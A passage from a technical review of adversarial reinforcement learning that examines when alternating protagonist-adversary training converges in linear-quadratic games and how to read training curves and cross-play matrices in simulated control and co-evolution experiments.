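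The reason is in the cost formula. With L fixed, the adversary keeps paying 2.0736 × 2.5606² ≈ 13.6 per unit of squared state, whatever the protagonist does. Combined with the state cost of 1, this leaves

1 − 2.0736 × 2.5606² ≈ −12.6.

The protagonist now faces a cost of (K² − 12.6)x² at each step. When K is closer to zero than about −3.55, this cost is negative, so the protagonist gains by letting the state grow. Its total cost falls towards minus infinity as K approaches −2.92, where m reaches 1.

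The cost formula gives the following values along the way:

| K | Total cost against the frozen attack | Total cost under the best attack on that K |
|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| −6.0 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
| −5.4957 (equilibrium) | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| −5.0 | 12.5 | 40.9 |
| −4.0 | 4.6 | No limit |
| −3.0 | −53.7 | No limit |

The adversary gap is the difference between the two cost columns. It starts at zero and widens throughout the block, although the adversary's policy has not changed. The frozen attack eventually helps the protagonist. At K = −6.6, the protagonist overcorrects, so the state changes sign at each step, and the attack makes the overshoot worse. When K is weaker than −6, the protagonist undercorrects, and the same attack pushes the state back towards zero. At K = −3, the system is stable only because of this push. The best attack on the equilibrium protagonist has the opposite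 sign to the frozen attack.

A shorter block would have avoided this. With a step size of 0.005, K passes its equilibrium value at the tenth update and leaves the robustly stabilising range at the twentieth. Lowering the cost against the frozen attack also lowers the worst-case cost until K passes its equilibrium value, but raises it after that.

An adversary can therefore converge fully within its block while the joint process fails. A test at the end of the adversary's block would correctly identify the adversary as a best response to K = −6.6, but it would give no information about the next protagonist. Best responses also failed in matching pennies, but play could continue there, whereas an unstable system ends training.

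Repeated best responses converge in some linear-quadratic games. *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2025) reports convergence in games where the two players have different, partial information. But the example at K = −6.6 shows that convergence must be argued separately for each game and schedule.

### One protagonist step at a time

Zhang, Hu and Başar propose a double-loop algorithm, an extreme form of the timescale separation described earlier:

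1. Start with a robustly stabilising K.
2. Freeze K. Start the adversary from an L that keeps the system stable, such as zero, and train it to its best response.
3. Freeze that L and take one small step in K.
4. Go back to step 2.

Both players use natural gradient steps, which divide the ordinary gradient by a measure of how large the visited states are. The inner loop keeps the system stable and converges at a linear rate, meaning that each adversary update eventually cuts the remaining error by at least a fixed fraction. The outer loop keeps K robustly stabilising and brings it to the equilibrium at a rate of O(1/N), where N is the number of protagonist updates. These guarantees need exact gradients, sufficiently small steps and a robustly stabilising initial K. The O(1/N) proof also assumes that the inner loop finds the adversary's exact best response, although in practice the loop must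 stop after a finite number of updates.

In the example, the theorem allows step sizes up to about 0.018 from K = −6.6. With a step size of 0.005, the first step moves K only to −6.37, and the worst-case cost falls from 54.1 to 44.0. The adversary then retrains, so the protagonist has little time to exploit an outdated attack. Near the equilibrium, each step removes about 12 per cent of the remaining error, which is much faster than O(1/N). Zhang, Hu and Başar also note that faster rates hold locally.

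The step size needs a limit because the worst-case cost stays finite right up to the edge of the robustly stabilising range. In the example, the cost is 34.0 at equilibrium, only about 65 at one edge and 48 at the other, and infinite just outside. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with ordinary linear control, where the cost grows without limit near the edge of stability and so keeps a descending learner inside. With an adversary, the cost provides no such barrier, so a proof has to show that the chosen updates keep the learner inside the range.

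*Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) updates the adversary more slowly than the other player and uses a projection, which returns a policy to a permitted set after an update. Its O(1/t) rate applies to the squared gradient averaged over the run, not to the last policy. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) removes the projection and finds a linear convergence rate close to equilibrium.

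Zhang, Hu and Başar also simulated schedules that don't wait for a full best response. Single alternating steps, and even simultaneous steps of equal size, converged in most simulations that began with a robustly stabilising K, though they have no proof for either schedule. Some runs with a few adversary updates per protagonist step failed from equally good starting points, so a longer adversary block is not always safer. When the initial K was not robustly stabilising, these schedules converged only sometimes. Zhang, Hu and Başar left open exactly which starting conditions the schedules need.

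Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the study in 2020, noted that globally linear systems are rare in practice, that the controller sees the full state, and that the guaranteed rate is slow. One reviewer also asked why a developer who knows A, B and C would not use classical robust control instead. Classical methods are the obvious choice for such a system. The example is more useful as a warning about alternating training, which fails here even though the system is linear, the state is fully visible and the equilibrium is known exactly.

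### Repairing the starting policy

A developer can fix some bad starting values of K before adversarial training begins. The method of Zhang, Hu and Başar measures the H∞ norm at slightly different values of K and moves K in the direction that lowers the norm, until it is below 1. At K = −4.6 the norm is about 1.33, and it falls below 1 as K passes −4.95. With this repair done first, training with single steps by each player converged to the equilibrium from a start where it had previously failed.

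The method doesn't need A, B and C if the developer can estimate the norm from data, but it must start from a stabilising K. It worked in simulation, but without a proof. The norm is not smooth everywhere, so ordinary gradient theory doesn't fully apply. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) continues work on this kind of search by applying optimisation from function values alone to H∞ control.

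### Learning from samples

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave the first guarantees for learning this game from simulated attempts. Their games last a fixed number of steps, and their nested algorithm estimates gradients from observed costs. The theory needs a margin of safety, because an estimated gradient could otherwise push K out of the robust set. *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Wu, Barakat and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of samples needed for an error of ε from the order of ε⁻⁹ to ε⁻², ignoring logarithms. Halving the error then takes about four times as many samples instead of 512. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because the older one measures error by average gradients and the newer one by the cost of the last policy.

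Wu and colleagues also prove that, with exact gradients, the last iterate converges at a linear rate from any suitable starting point, which improves on O(1/N). But they too treat only finite-horizon games, leaving out infinite-horizon ones because those also raise the question of stability, which was the problem in both examples above.

Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos (2026), in *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, avoid alternating learning by estimating A, B and C from observed play, then solving for both equilibrium policies at once. An estimated system may have no stabilising equilibrium even when the true one does, so their algorithm moves from the last acceptable model towards the new estimate only as far as the equilibrium equations remain safely solvable. The total excess cost after T steps grows in proportion to √T, so the average excess per step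 shrinks towards zero. The first model must already pass the safety checks, and both players must vary their actions enough for the system to be estimated.

### Nonlinear systems

No comparable convergence proof covers neural-network policies on nonlinear machines, but developers still use the same schedule for them. For example, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses PPO to train controllers for small aircraft, alternately freezing each player while its opponent learns.

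The linear examples suggest checking the protagonist's robustness during training as well as the adversary's progress. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a condition that can be used to check robustness in nonlinear systems. It requires the state to stay inside a chosen region and can limit the size of the resulting error relative to the disturbance. A neural network verifier can check the condition, but only on bounded sets of states and disturbances. Passing the check would certify the controller on those sets but would not show that the adversary had converged.

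Other researchers try to restrain the adversary. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that for machines that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, so they add a stability constraint to training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, instead reward the adversary for the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance. A stronger disturbance therefore benefits the adversary only if the accumulated cost grows proportionally faster than the accumulated squared disturbance.

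On a simulated double pendulum, Lee and Lee's method had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every tested force, including one beyond the training limit, and in eight of nine combinations of altered masses. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. These results concern the protagonist's robustness and don't show whether the adversary was near a best response. Lee and Lee also state that their ratio gives no formal H∞-style guarantee, because it measures one learned attack instead of the worst possible one.

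## What training curves show in simulated control experiments

Nobody can calculate the worst attack on a neural-network controller in advance, so papers on nonlinear tasks usually use training curves as evidence of convergence. Most experiments below use MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies, on tasks such as making a two-legged walker run or a one-legged hopper hop. Their curves take a few recurring shapes, and the same shape can have several causes.

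### What the curves plot

The most direct curve plots the protagonist's return under the current attack, J(p, a). The attack changes during the run, so each point measures the protagonist against a different opponent. A rise from 50 to 60 may come from a better protagonist or a worse adversary.

In a zero-sum game, the adversary's reward curve is the protagonist's turned upside down, so it adds no information. It becomes useful when the two rewards don't sum to zero, as in the lunar landing experiment of Leiva-Vélez and colleagues, where only the lander's reward includes a penalty for thrust. Plotting both curves would show whether an attack made the lander miss or just waste fuel.

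Many papers plot the return without any attack. *UACER* and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, which share several authors, both remove the adversary every five iterations (an iteration is one update block for each player) and average the protagonist's return over a range of altered masses and friction levels. Every point on the curve comes from the same test, so changes in the curve reflect only the protagonist. But the curve doesn't measure performance under attack, so it would show a high return for the conventionally trained Ant described earlier, which failed badly under a learned attack.

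Some papers also report losses, the errors that the networks are trained to reduce. The most common is the loss of the critic, a network that estimates future return. It measures how far the critic's predictions are from targets built from observed rewards and the critic's own predictions for later states. A low loss means that recent experience is predictable, so the loss can be low even when a simulated walker falls over in the same way on every attempt.

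### The saw-tooth

In alternating training, the return falls while the adversary learns and rises while the protagonist learns, so a plot that covers both blocks shows a saw-tooth.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues report this pattern in their third stage of training. They first trained the lander without disturbances, then with random disturbances of increasing intensity, and finally in alternating blocks against the adversary, using PPO for both players. The random disturbances moved the curve only slightly because the lander quickly compensated. The adversary lowered the curve more, and the lander then learned to counter its attack.

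The height of each tooth gives a lower bound on one of the gaps. The protagonist is fixed during an adversary block, so the adversary policy reached by the end would have lowered the return by the same amount at the start. The adversary gap at the start of the block was therefore at least as large as the fall in return. Likewise, the protagonist gap at the start of a protagonist block was at least as large as the rise in return during that block. For example, if the return falls from 80 to 50 and then climbs back to 78, the adversary gap was at least 30 before the first block and the protagonist gap was at least 28 before the second.

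If the swings in reward stay the same size over many rounds, the agent and adversary keep leaving equilibrium, even if the peaks are level. In matching pennies with full best responses, the reward swings between −1 and 1 forever. Shrinking swings are a better sign of convergence, but they can also result from shorter training blocks or a falling learning rate.

The landing study is preliminary, and Leiva-Vélez and colleagues don't state how many training runs its curve represents. In the final tests, with 100 simulated descents per setting, the adversarially trained lander coped better with strong disturbances but lost some precision under mild ones. A saw-tooth training curve can't show this loss. The researchers interpret the results as partial specialisation to the adversary's attacks and suggest mixing undisturbed, random and adversarial descents throughout training.

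### Rising returns against a learning adversary

A second common curve climbs steadily even though the adversary keeps learning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* reports such curves for its method, RACER, on four tasks, with five independent runs per task, each using a different random seed. Each run has 200 iterations, and in each iteration each player gets five attempts of up to 500 steps, for a total of up to half a million steps per player.

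RACER changes the adversary's reward from −r, the negative of the protagonist's, to −(r + R), where R measures how close the protagonist is to losing control. For the walker, R grows when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, when the body leans, or when it moves too fast. This gives the adversary an incentive to ease off when the walker is about to fall. The rationale is that pushing a falling walker teaches it very little. On the walking task, easing off in risky states gave higher and less variable returns than ignoring risk, while attacking harder in those states severely destabilised training.

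These curves plot only the protagonist's return, so they don't measure the adversary's strength separately. RACER's adversary is also deliberately restrained, which could make the return rise more smoothly. A retraining test at the end of the run gives better evidence. In this test, an adversary given further training attacks the frozen protagonist. RACER's walker scored 300, compared with 258 for the original method of Pinto and colleagues. On a hopper balancing task, RACER averaged 190, compared with 153, but its standard deviation across seeds was also about 190, so five runs can't establish a difference.

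*UACER* leaves the adversary's goal alone and changes the critics. It trains five for each player and uses

estimated return = average of the five + β × their standard deviation.

The weight β starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19 by the end of training, so each player favours actions whose value is uncertain early on and relies more on the average later. RACER's underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid optimism. If one critic predicts 100 and the other 60, SAC uses 60, which is 20 below their average. An adversary makes such disagreements larger, so RACER also penalises them.

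Both papers report smoother curves after these changes to the critics. Therefore, part of the roughness in an adversarial training curve probably comes from poor estimates of future return rather than from the contest between the players.

*UACER* measures this roughness as the average percentage drop from one evaluation to the next. On the walking task, the drop was 1.7 per cent for UACER, 3.9 per cent for the method of Pinto and colleagues, and 3.4 per cent for ordinary SAC training, which has no adversary. On the hopping task, it was 33.4 per cent for SAC and 30.2 per cent for the method of Pinto and colleagues. Training can therefore be rough without an adversary, so a comparison run without one is needed before attributing a rough curve to the adversary.

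The paper also says that UACER inherits a guarantee of convergence to equilibrium from the methods it builds on, including that of Pinto and colleagues. The linear examples in the previous section show that Pinto and colleagues' method can fail even with exact gradients. UACER's own theorem is about the accuracy of the critics, not the convergence of the two policies. It assumes that each critic is correct on average, and its proof leaves out the error that remains when only five critics are averaged.

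### An adversary that makes the task impossible

A fast adversary helps the protagonist in some of the theorems discussed earlier, but in experiments it can stop the protagonist from learning anything useful. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports this in a simulated highway task. The protagonist drives a car that must merge from a ramp, and the adversary controls how aggressively another car accelerates. The adversary took three updates for each protagonist update, and after about 20 iterations it had learned to block the lane. The protagonist learned only to drive into the end of the ramp, and its reward fell to the lowest possible level and stayed there, even though the tests had no adversary.

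This curve is flat, and both players may well have converged. If the block leaves the car no way to merge, as Huang and colleagues describe, then neither player can do better by changing its policy. Both gaps are then zero, so the pair is in equilibrium with a very low return, and more training would change nothing. The problem is the attack budget, which allows an attack that no protagonist can counter.

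Huang and colleagues change the adversary's goal to avoid this. They describe training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The protagonist leads, and the adversary maximises

α × (−protagonist's return) + (1 − α) × best achievable return under the same attack.

A third agent, trained separately against each attack, estimates the best achievable return. Suppose both agents get a return of 0 under an impossible attack, while under a difficult one the protagonist gets 20 and the third agent gets 80. At α = 1, the adversary is rewarded only for damage, so it chooses the impossible attack. At α = 0.5, the impossible attack scores 0 and the difficult one scores 30, so the adversary chooses the difficult attack, from which the protagonist can learn something.

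The method also changes how the protagonist learns. An ordinary gradient step treats the adversary's policy as fixed, while the modified step adds a term for how the adversary would respond to the protagonist's update. This term needs second derivatives, and the computation grows with the square of the number of policy parameters. With both changes and α = 0.5, the car learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane, out of the other car's way.

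The highway experiment changes the game and the learning rule together, so it can't show which change helped. It also has no zero-sum run in which both players update equally often, so the three-to-one update ratio may not have caused the collapse. A separate comparison kept the game fixed at α = 0.5 and varied only the learning rule. The response-aware rule gave a steadier curve, with less variation across five seeds, than either one or three ordinary adversary updates per protagonist update. This supports the response-aware rule, but neither this comparison nor the linear control simulations clearly show which update ratio a developer should choose.

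Oscillation would look different from this collapse. It requires a game in which neither player can gain a lasting advantage, such as matching pennies. The highway adversary gained a lasting advantage, so the policies did not oscillate.

### Adding noise to escape a trap

Two years earlier, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, had tried to free learners that stop in the wrong place. One of their examples is the function

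f(x, y) = xy − x²y²,

where the protagonist chooses x to raise f, the adversary chooses y to lower it, and both numbers lie between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, with a return of 0. But both slopes are also zero wherever xy = 0.5, and the return there is 0.25. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that in the limit of very small steps, gradient learning ends on this curve whenever it starts with xy above 0.5. The extragradient method does the same.

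At x = 0.5, y = 1, the return is flat and neither policy moves, but the adversary is far from a best response. Moving to y = −2 would lower the return from 0.25 to −2, so the adversary gap is 2.25. Even a small increase in y, to 1.1, lowers the return to 0.2475, and the adversary's gradient then points towards larger y. But the protagonist's gradient is more than twice as large, so the protagonist reacts more strongly and brings xy back to 0.5.

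Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics addresses this problem by adding random noise to every gradient step. The noise pushes the pair off the curve, and xy then moves towards zero on average. In simulations, the noisy method escaped after a few iterations near the trap. The extragradient method did well without noise when the run started close to the equilibrium.

Kamalaruban and colleagues then trained controllers on eight MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each. The executed action was 90 per cent the protagonist's and 10 per cent the adversary's. The Langevin controllers generally did better than the alternatives when the mass of the body changed, including on an inverted pendulum task where an earlier method had failed. These tests ran the final policies without an adversary, so they don't show that the noise led to better attacks. The comparison also somewhat favoured the new method, because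 the researchers tried 24 combinations of noise settings for it and only six for the baselines. Langevin noise produced comparable robustness when they trained a single agent with no adversary, which suggests that much of the benefit may not come from escaping traps in the game.

Later results were less favourable. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2024) tested a SAC version of the Langevin method on 15 control tasks. It was 20 per cent more robust than ordinary SAC to altered masses and friction, but its performance was 16.6 per cent lower. In *UACER*, the same version scored zero on all five seeds of a task where a cart must swing up a pole and receives no reward until the pole is nearly upright. Noise can move a learner away from a point where the slope is zero, but it is much less useful when every nearby policy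 earns no reward.

### Starting with a random adversary

Reddi and colleagues introduced a gentler start. Their method, QARL, begins with an adversary that acts almost at random and gradually makes it more purposeful. The adversary chooses an action with probability proportional to

exp(−protagonist's expected return / temperature).

Suppose one push would leave the protagonist with 60 and another with 20. The adversary chooses the more damaging push about 52 per cent of the time at a temperature of 400, 73 per cent at 40, and 98 per cent at 10. This is the entropy penalty described in the theory section, and it shrinks as the temperature falls.

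QARL lowers the temperature only while the protagonist's estimated return stays above a threshold, which was 5 on the hopping task. If the estimate is below the threshold, the temperature stops falling, and the return can level off against an adversary that is still partly random. Reddi and colleagues plot the temperature beside the return for the hopper, and a reader needs both curves to know how strong the adversary was at each point in training.

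Over the 15 tasks, QARL improved performance by 4.2 per cent and robustness by 48.7 per cent relative to ordinary SAC. Pinto and colleagues' method reduced performance by 5.7 per cent and improved robustness by 10.1 per cent. A variant that increased the adversary's maximum force, instead of its purposefulness, did worse than SAC on both measures.

When *UACER* repeated part of this comparison, QARL's advantage over the older method mostly disappeared. The scores below are average returns against an adversary trained on the frozen protagonist:

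| Task | QARL, 2024 (10 seeds) | Pinto method, 2024 (10 seeds) | QARL, rerun (5 seeds) | Pinto method, rerun (5 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole swing-up, sparse reward | 203 | 47 | 111 | 107 |
| Walker, running | 336 | 308 | 254 | 258 |
| Hopper, hopping | 46 | 40 | 9 | 14 |
| Cheetah, running | 340 | 316 | 293 | 268 |

The rerun has only five seeds, so it doesn't refute the original result, but QARL's lead is clearly less certain than the 2024 figures suggest. RACER's paper doesn't provide a separate check, because its figures for the older methods on the two running tasks match those in *UACER* to three decimal places and almost certainly come from the same runs.

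The Stackelberg method, RACER and QARL all change the adversary's objective for at least part of the run. As with the regularised gap described earlier, an adversary that has converged under one of these objectives may still be far from the most damaging attack.

### Six explanations of a plateau

When the return under attack levels off, at least six explanations are possible. Each predicts something that the curve alone does not show:

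| Explanation | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| The adversary has reached a best response | New adversaries with different starting points can't lower the frozen protagonist's return any further |
| The adversary is at a local optimum | A restarted or randomly disturbed adversary finds a worse attack within the same budget |
| The attack budget is exhausted | The adversary's actions sit at their limits, and only raising those limits allows more damage |
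| A player has lost its learning signal | That player's rewards barely vary whatever it tries, and learning resumes when the task becomes easier for it |
| Both players are improving at matching rates | Newer adversaries do more damage to the same protagonist, and newer protagonists do better against the same adversary |
| The learning rate has decayed | The curve flattens when the schedule reaches small steps, and restoring the rate makes it move again |

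Some of these can be true together. An adversary that has exhausted its budget may also be at a best response, because the worst permitted attack often uses the maximum force. But maximum force doesn't prove that the attack is good, since the adversary may be pushing in the wrong direction. A developer therefore needs to retrain within the old limits as well as raise them.

In RACER's pole-balancing experiment, the adversary probably exhausted its budget, since it could apply a force of at most 0.005 to the pole. RACER, QARL and the method of Pinto and colleagues all finished with about 498 of a possible 500 points against a further trained adversary. With scores this close to the maximum, the curves would have levelled off whether or not the adversary had learned anything useful.

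Testing policies against a stronger adversary than they faced in training can reveal differences that were hidden during training. Reddi and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to cross a maze while an adversary blew wind at it, then tested it in winds up to four times as strong. The robot trained with QARL had learned to anchor itself with one leg and withstood the strongest wind, but the robot trained with the method of Pinto and colleagues had settled on a poor policy and could not.

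A lost learning signal is easiest to recognise when the return is at its floor, as on the highway, but it can also affect only part of a run. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* plots the walker's height, uprightness and speed at 50,000 randomly chosen training steps. Under a standard adversary, the walker has fallen or nearly stopped in many of these states. A developer can make the same plot during training to check whether the protagonist is still practising the task. The adversary can lose its signal too. The lunar lander's adversary receives its reward only at the end of a descent, so if every attack it tries leads to an equally good landing, the rewards give it no basis for choosing between them.

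Matched progress and cycling are hard to tell apart on a return curve. In a cycle, the newest adversary lowers the current protagonist's return but may be weaker than an older adversary against other protagonists. Telling the two apart requires a cross-play matrix, which the next section covers.

The learning rate is the easiest explanation to check because the developer sets it. Kamalaruban and colleagues note that it is common to reduce it towards zero. A plateau that appears at the same point in the schedule on every task is suspicious. The same applies to any other setting that shrinks during training. In the Langevin experiments, the noise halves about every 13,900 updates, so almost none is left after half a million updates. If the adversary is in a trap by then, the noise is too weak to free it.

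### How smoothing and averaging hide cycles

A moving average as long as the cycle can flatten it almost completely, as the xy orbit discussed earlier showed. Averaging over seeds has a similar effect. Suppose the return in every run swings 20 points above and below the same level, but the runs peak at different times. The average of n runs then typically swings by about 20/√n, which is about 9 points with five seeds and 6 with ten. Adding seeds makes the average look more stable even though every run is still cycling.

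The shaded band around the curve can still show signs of this. In the same example, the standard deviation across runs stays near 14 points however many seeds the developer adds. But five runs that have each settled at a different level would also produce a flat average with a wide, steady band. Plotting the runs separately distinguishes the two cases. A band that shows a confidence interval for the average is less helpful, because it narrows with more seeds.

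Averages can also hide very different scores across runs. On the pole swing-up task in *UACER*, QARL averaged 111 with a reported spread of 189. The paper calls this spread a standard error, while RACER's paper calls the same kind of figure a standard deviation. It must be a standard deviation, because a standard error of 189 over five runs would imply a standard deviation of about 423, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 500 with an average of 111. A standard deviation of 189 means that at least one run scored above 360 while the other four averaged less than 50.

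The timing of evaluations can also hide or distort cycles in training curves. *UACER* and RACER evaluate the protagonist every five iterations, which gives about 40 points per run. A cycle that repeats every five iterations would look flat, and one that repeats every six would look like a slow swing lasting 30 iterations. Both methods also alternate update blocks, so a test that always follows the protagonist's block records only the peaks in its return. Measuring the return under attack after each player's block would show the full range of this oscillation with little extra computation.

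Measures of roughness have a similar weakness. The average drop between successive evaluations is large for a jagged curve but small for a slow cycle, which spreads its fall over many evaluations. If a protagonist loses half its return over 20 evaluations and then regains it, its return falls by only about 3.4 per cent per evaluation on the way down, which is about as rough as ordinary SAC training on the walker.

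## Comparing saved versions of the adversary and the protagonist

A training curve only shows how the protagonist performs against the adversary from the same point in training. With checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policies, a developer can change one player at a time, pairing the current protagonist with an adversary from early in the run, or an early protagonist with the current adversary. Researchers who evolved competing robots in the 1990s had the same trouble interpreting their score curves, and many of the tests come from their work.

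### The Red Queen effect

Their method, competitive co-evolution, keeps two populations of controllers, such as one for predator robots and one for prey robots. Each controller plays against members of the other population and receives a score, called its fitness. The program copies the best controllers with small random changes, discards the worst, and repeats this for many generations. Each population's opponents therefore keep changing, as in adversarial training.

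In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that a species must adapt as fast as its competitors just to keep its fitness steady. He named this after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay in place. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) points out that fitness can therefore stay level while both populations improve.

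*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) describes a related problem called detachment. One population gets so far ahead that the weaker one's own behavior hardly affects its score, so the weaker population drifts at random. The car that could never merge in the highway experiment was in a similar position. The paper also notes that a strong policy can look weak if it is tested at a bad point in a cycle. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best score against its current opponent may therefore keep the wrong one.

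### Tests across generations

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the current individual against ancestral opponents, a method known as CIAO. The experimenter saves the best predator and the best prey of every generation. After the run, each saved predator plays the saved prey from its own generation and every earlier one, and each saved prey plays the saved predators in the same way. If the predators have made lasting progress, each new one should still beat the prey of earlier generations.

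CIAO tests only against past opponents. A predator may beat all the old prey because its ancestors adapted to those particular opponents, and still do badly against a new one. Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* uses a master tournament, in which every saved predator plays every saved prey, including prey from later generations. For 100 generations, this takes 10,000 contests, and the results form a square grid. If progress were perfect, the grid would split along its diagonal, because every predator and prey would beat all opponents from earlier generations.

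The grid from their first experiment looked very different. They evolved controllers for two small wheeled robots in a simulated arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera, while the prey was twice as fast but could only sense objects within 3 or 4 centimetres. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations, in ten runs. Even in the best run, the predators did not do significantly better or worse against earlier prey than against later prey.

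This happened because the predator robots alternated between chasing the prey and waiting for them to come close, while the prey robots alternated between staying still near a wall and moving fast around the arena. Chasing works against prey that stay still, so the prey start moving fast. Waiting works against fast prey, so the predators stop chasing, and staying still becomes the best choice for the prey again. In the best run, the prey adopted fast movement at generation 21, dropped it after 15 generations, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98.

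Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, object that a master tournament counts how many opponents a controller beats but not which ones. If one controller beats 499 of 500 opponents and another beats 498, the first ranks higher even if it loses to the second. Their alternative, the dominance tournament, builds a list:

1. Put the champion of the first generation on the list.
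2. Let the next generation's champion play everyone on the list until it loses.
3. If it beats them all, add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every later generation.

A champion that beats the fourth entry but loses to the third does not join, so a cycle cannot extend the list. Stanley and Miikkulainen used this test on a duel in which two simulated robots gather food and each tries to collide with the other when it has more energy. Each comparison took 288 games. Over 13 runs of 500 generations with their full method, the list reached about 15 entries on average and never more than 19. A run therefore needed at most about 10,000 comparisons, while comparing every pair of champions would have taken almost 125,000.

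Adversarial training needs a slightly different rule, because an adversary can't play another adversary. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon suggest requiring a new entry to beat every entry from the other population. A developer would also have to decide what counts as a win, such as landing within a set distance of the pad. Miconi and Channon warn that the list discards a lot of information and that some earlier controllers may still beat the latest entry. They prefer to keep the master tournament but sample only every tenth generation, which cuts the number of contests in a 500-generation run from 250,000 to 2,500.

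### Progress behind a level curve

Simione and Nolfi applied tests of this kind to a much longer experiment. They evolved simulated predators and prey for 150,000 generations, with 80 robots in each population and five runs per algorithm. The prey's fitness was the fraction of the available time that it survived, and the predator's was one minus that fraction.

The main algorithm is designed to remove changes that help against current opponents but hurt against others. Ten predators evolve against ten prey for 100 generations, while the other 70 prey take no part. The program then tests the old and new predators against all 80 prey, giving more weight to results against strong prey, and keeps the best 80 predators. The prey evolve in the same way on their turn.

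Fitness against opponents of the same generation stayed fairly level throughout the run, drifting slowly in favour of the prey. The evolving population still improved against its current opponents in every part of the run, so the process never reached a stable state.

Tests across generations showed that both sides had improved. The final predators scored about 0.25 against the final prey but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The predators were the same in both tests, so the prey had become harder to catch. The final prey scored about 0.75 against the final predators and 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000, so the predators had also become better at catching them.

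Simione and Nolfi also tested different generations against the same opponents. Predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000 or earlier, although neither group had met those prey before. In the equivalent test, the prey kept improving until generation 120,000.

In a control algorithm, all 80 robots evolved against all 80 opponents, with none held out for a later check. The control showed no evidence of progress in either kind of test, even though each robot faced more opponents during training than in the main algorithm. The main algorithm's final predators also caught the control's prey significantly more easily than the main algorithm's own prey. The exact generation at which progress stopped is uncertain, because there were only five runs per algorithm and many significance tests, but the contrast between the two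 algorithms is more convincing.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

In adversarial training, the equivalent of a master tournament is a cross-play matrix, a table of the protagonist's return for every saved protagonist against every saved adversary. A later section discusses an example from Go.

The three examples below are invented. P1 to P4 are versions of the protagonist in the order they were saved, and A1 to A4 are the versions of the adversary saved at the same times. Higher numbers are better for the protagonist. A training curve would show only the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where each protagonist faces its matching adversary. Every number on that diagonal is 50, so all three runs have the same flat curve.

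In the first run, both players are making progress:

| Progress | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| P2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| P3 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| P4 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

The protagonist is the same along each row, so numbers that fall from left to right mean that the adversary is getting stronger. Numbers that rise down a column mean that the protagonist is getting stronger against the same adversary.

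In the second run, the players are going in circles:

| Cycling | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| P2 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| P3 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| P4 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

P2 raises the return against A1 from 50 to 80, and A2 then lowers P2's return to 50. Both are real gains against the current opponent, as in the first run. But P3 scores only 50 against A1, so it has lost what P2 learned, and its row is identical to P1's.

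Comparing only neighbouring versions would not reveal this cycle. The matrix has to cover at least one full cycle, with checkpoints close enough together to show it. If the developer had saved only versions 1 and 3, every entry would be 50 and the run would look finished. Sampling every tenth generation could also hide a cycle that repeats every ten generations, though uneven spacing between checkpoints would reduce this risk.

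In the third run, the protagonist forgets an old attack:

| Forgetting | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 50 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| P2 | 65 | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| P3 | 70 | 65 | 50 | 40 |
| P4 | 25 | 70 | 65 | 50 |

The protagonist's return against A1 rises to 70 and then drops to 25, while P4 does better than its predecessors against the newer attacks. The training curve doesn't show this drop because A1 is no longer used in training. An adversary can also forget, in which case returns rise from left to right along a row because newer adversaries do less damage to the same protagonist.

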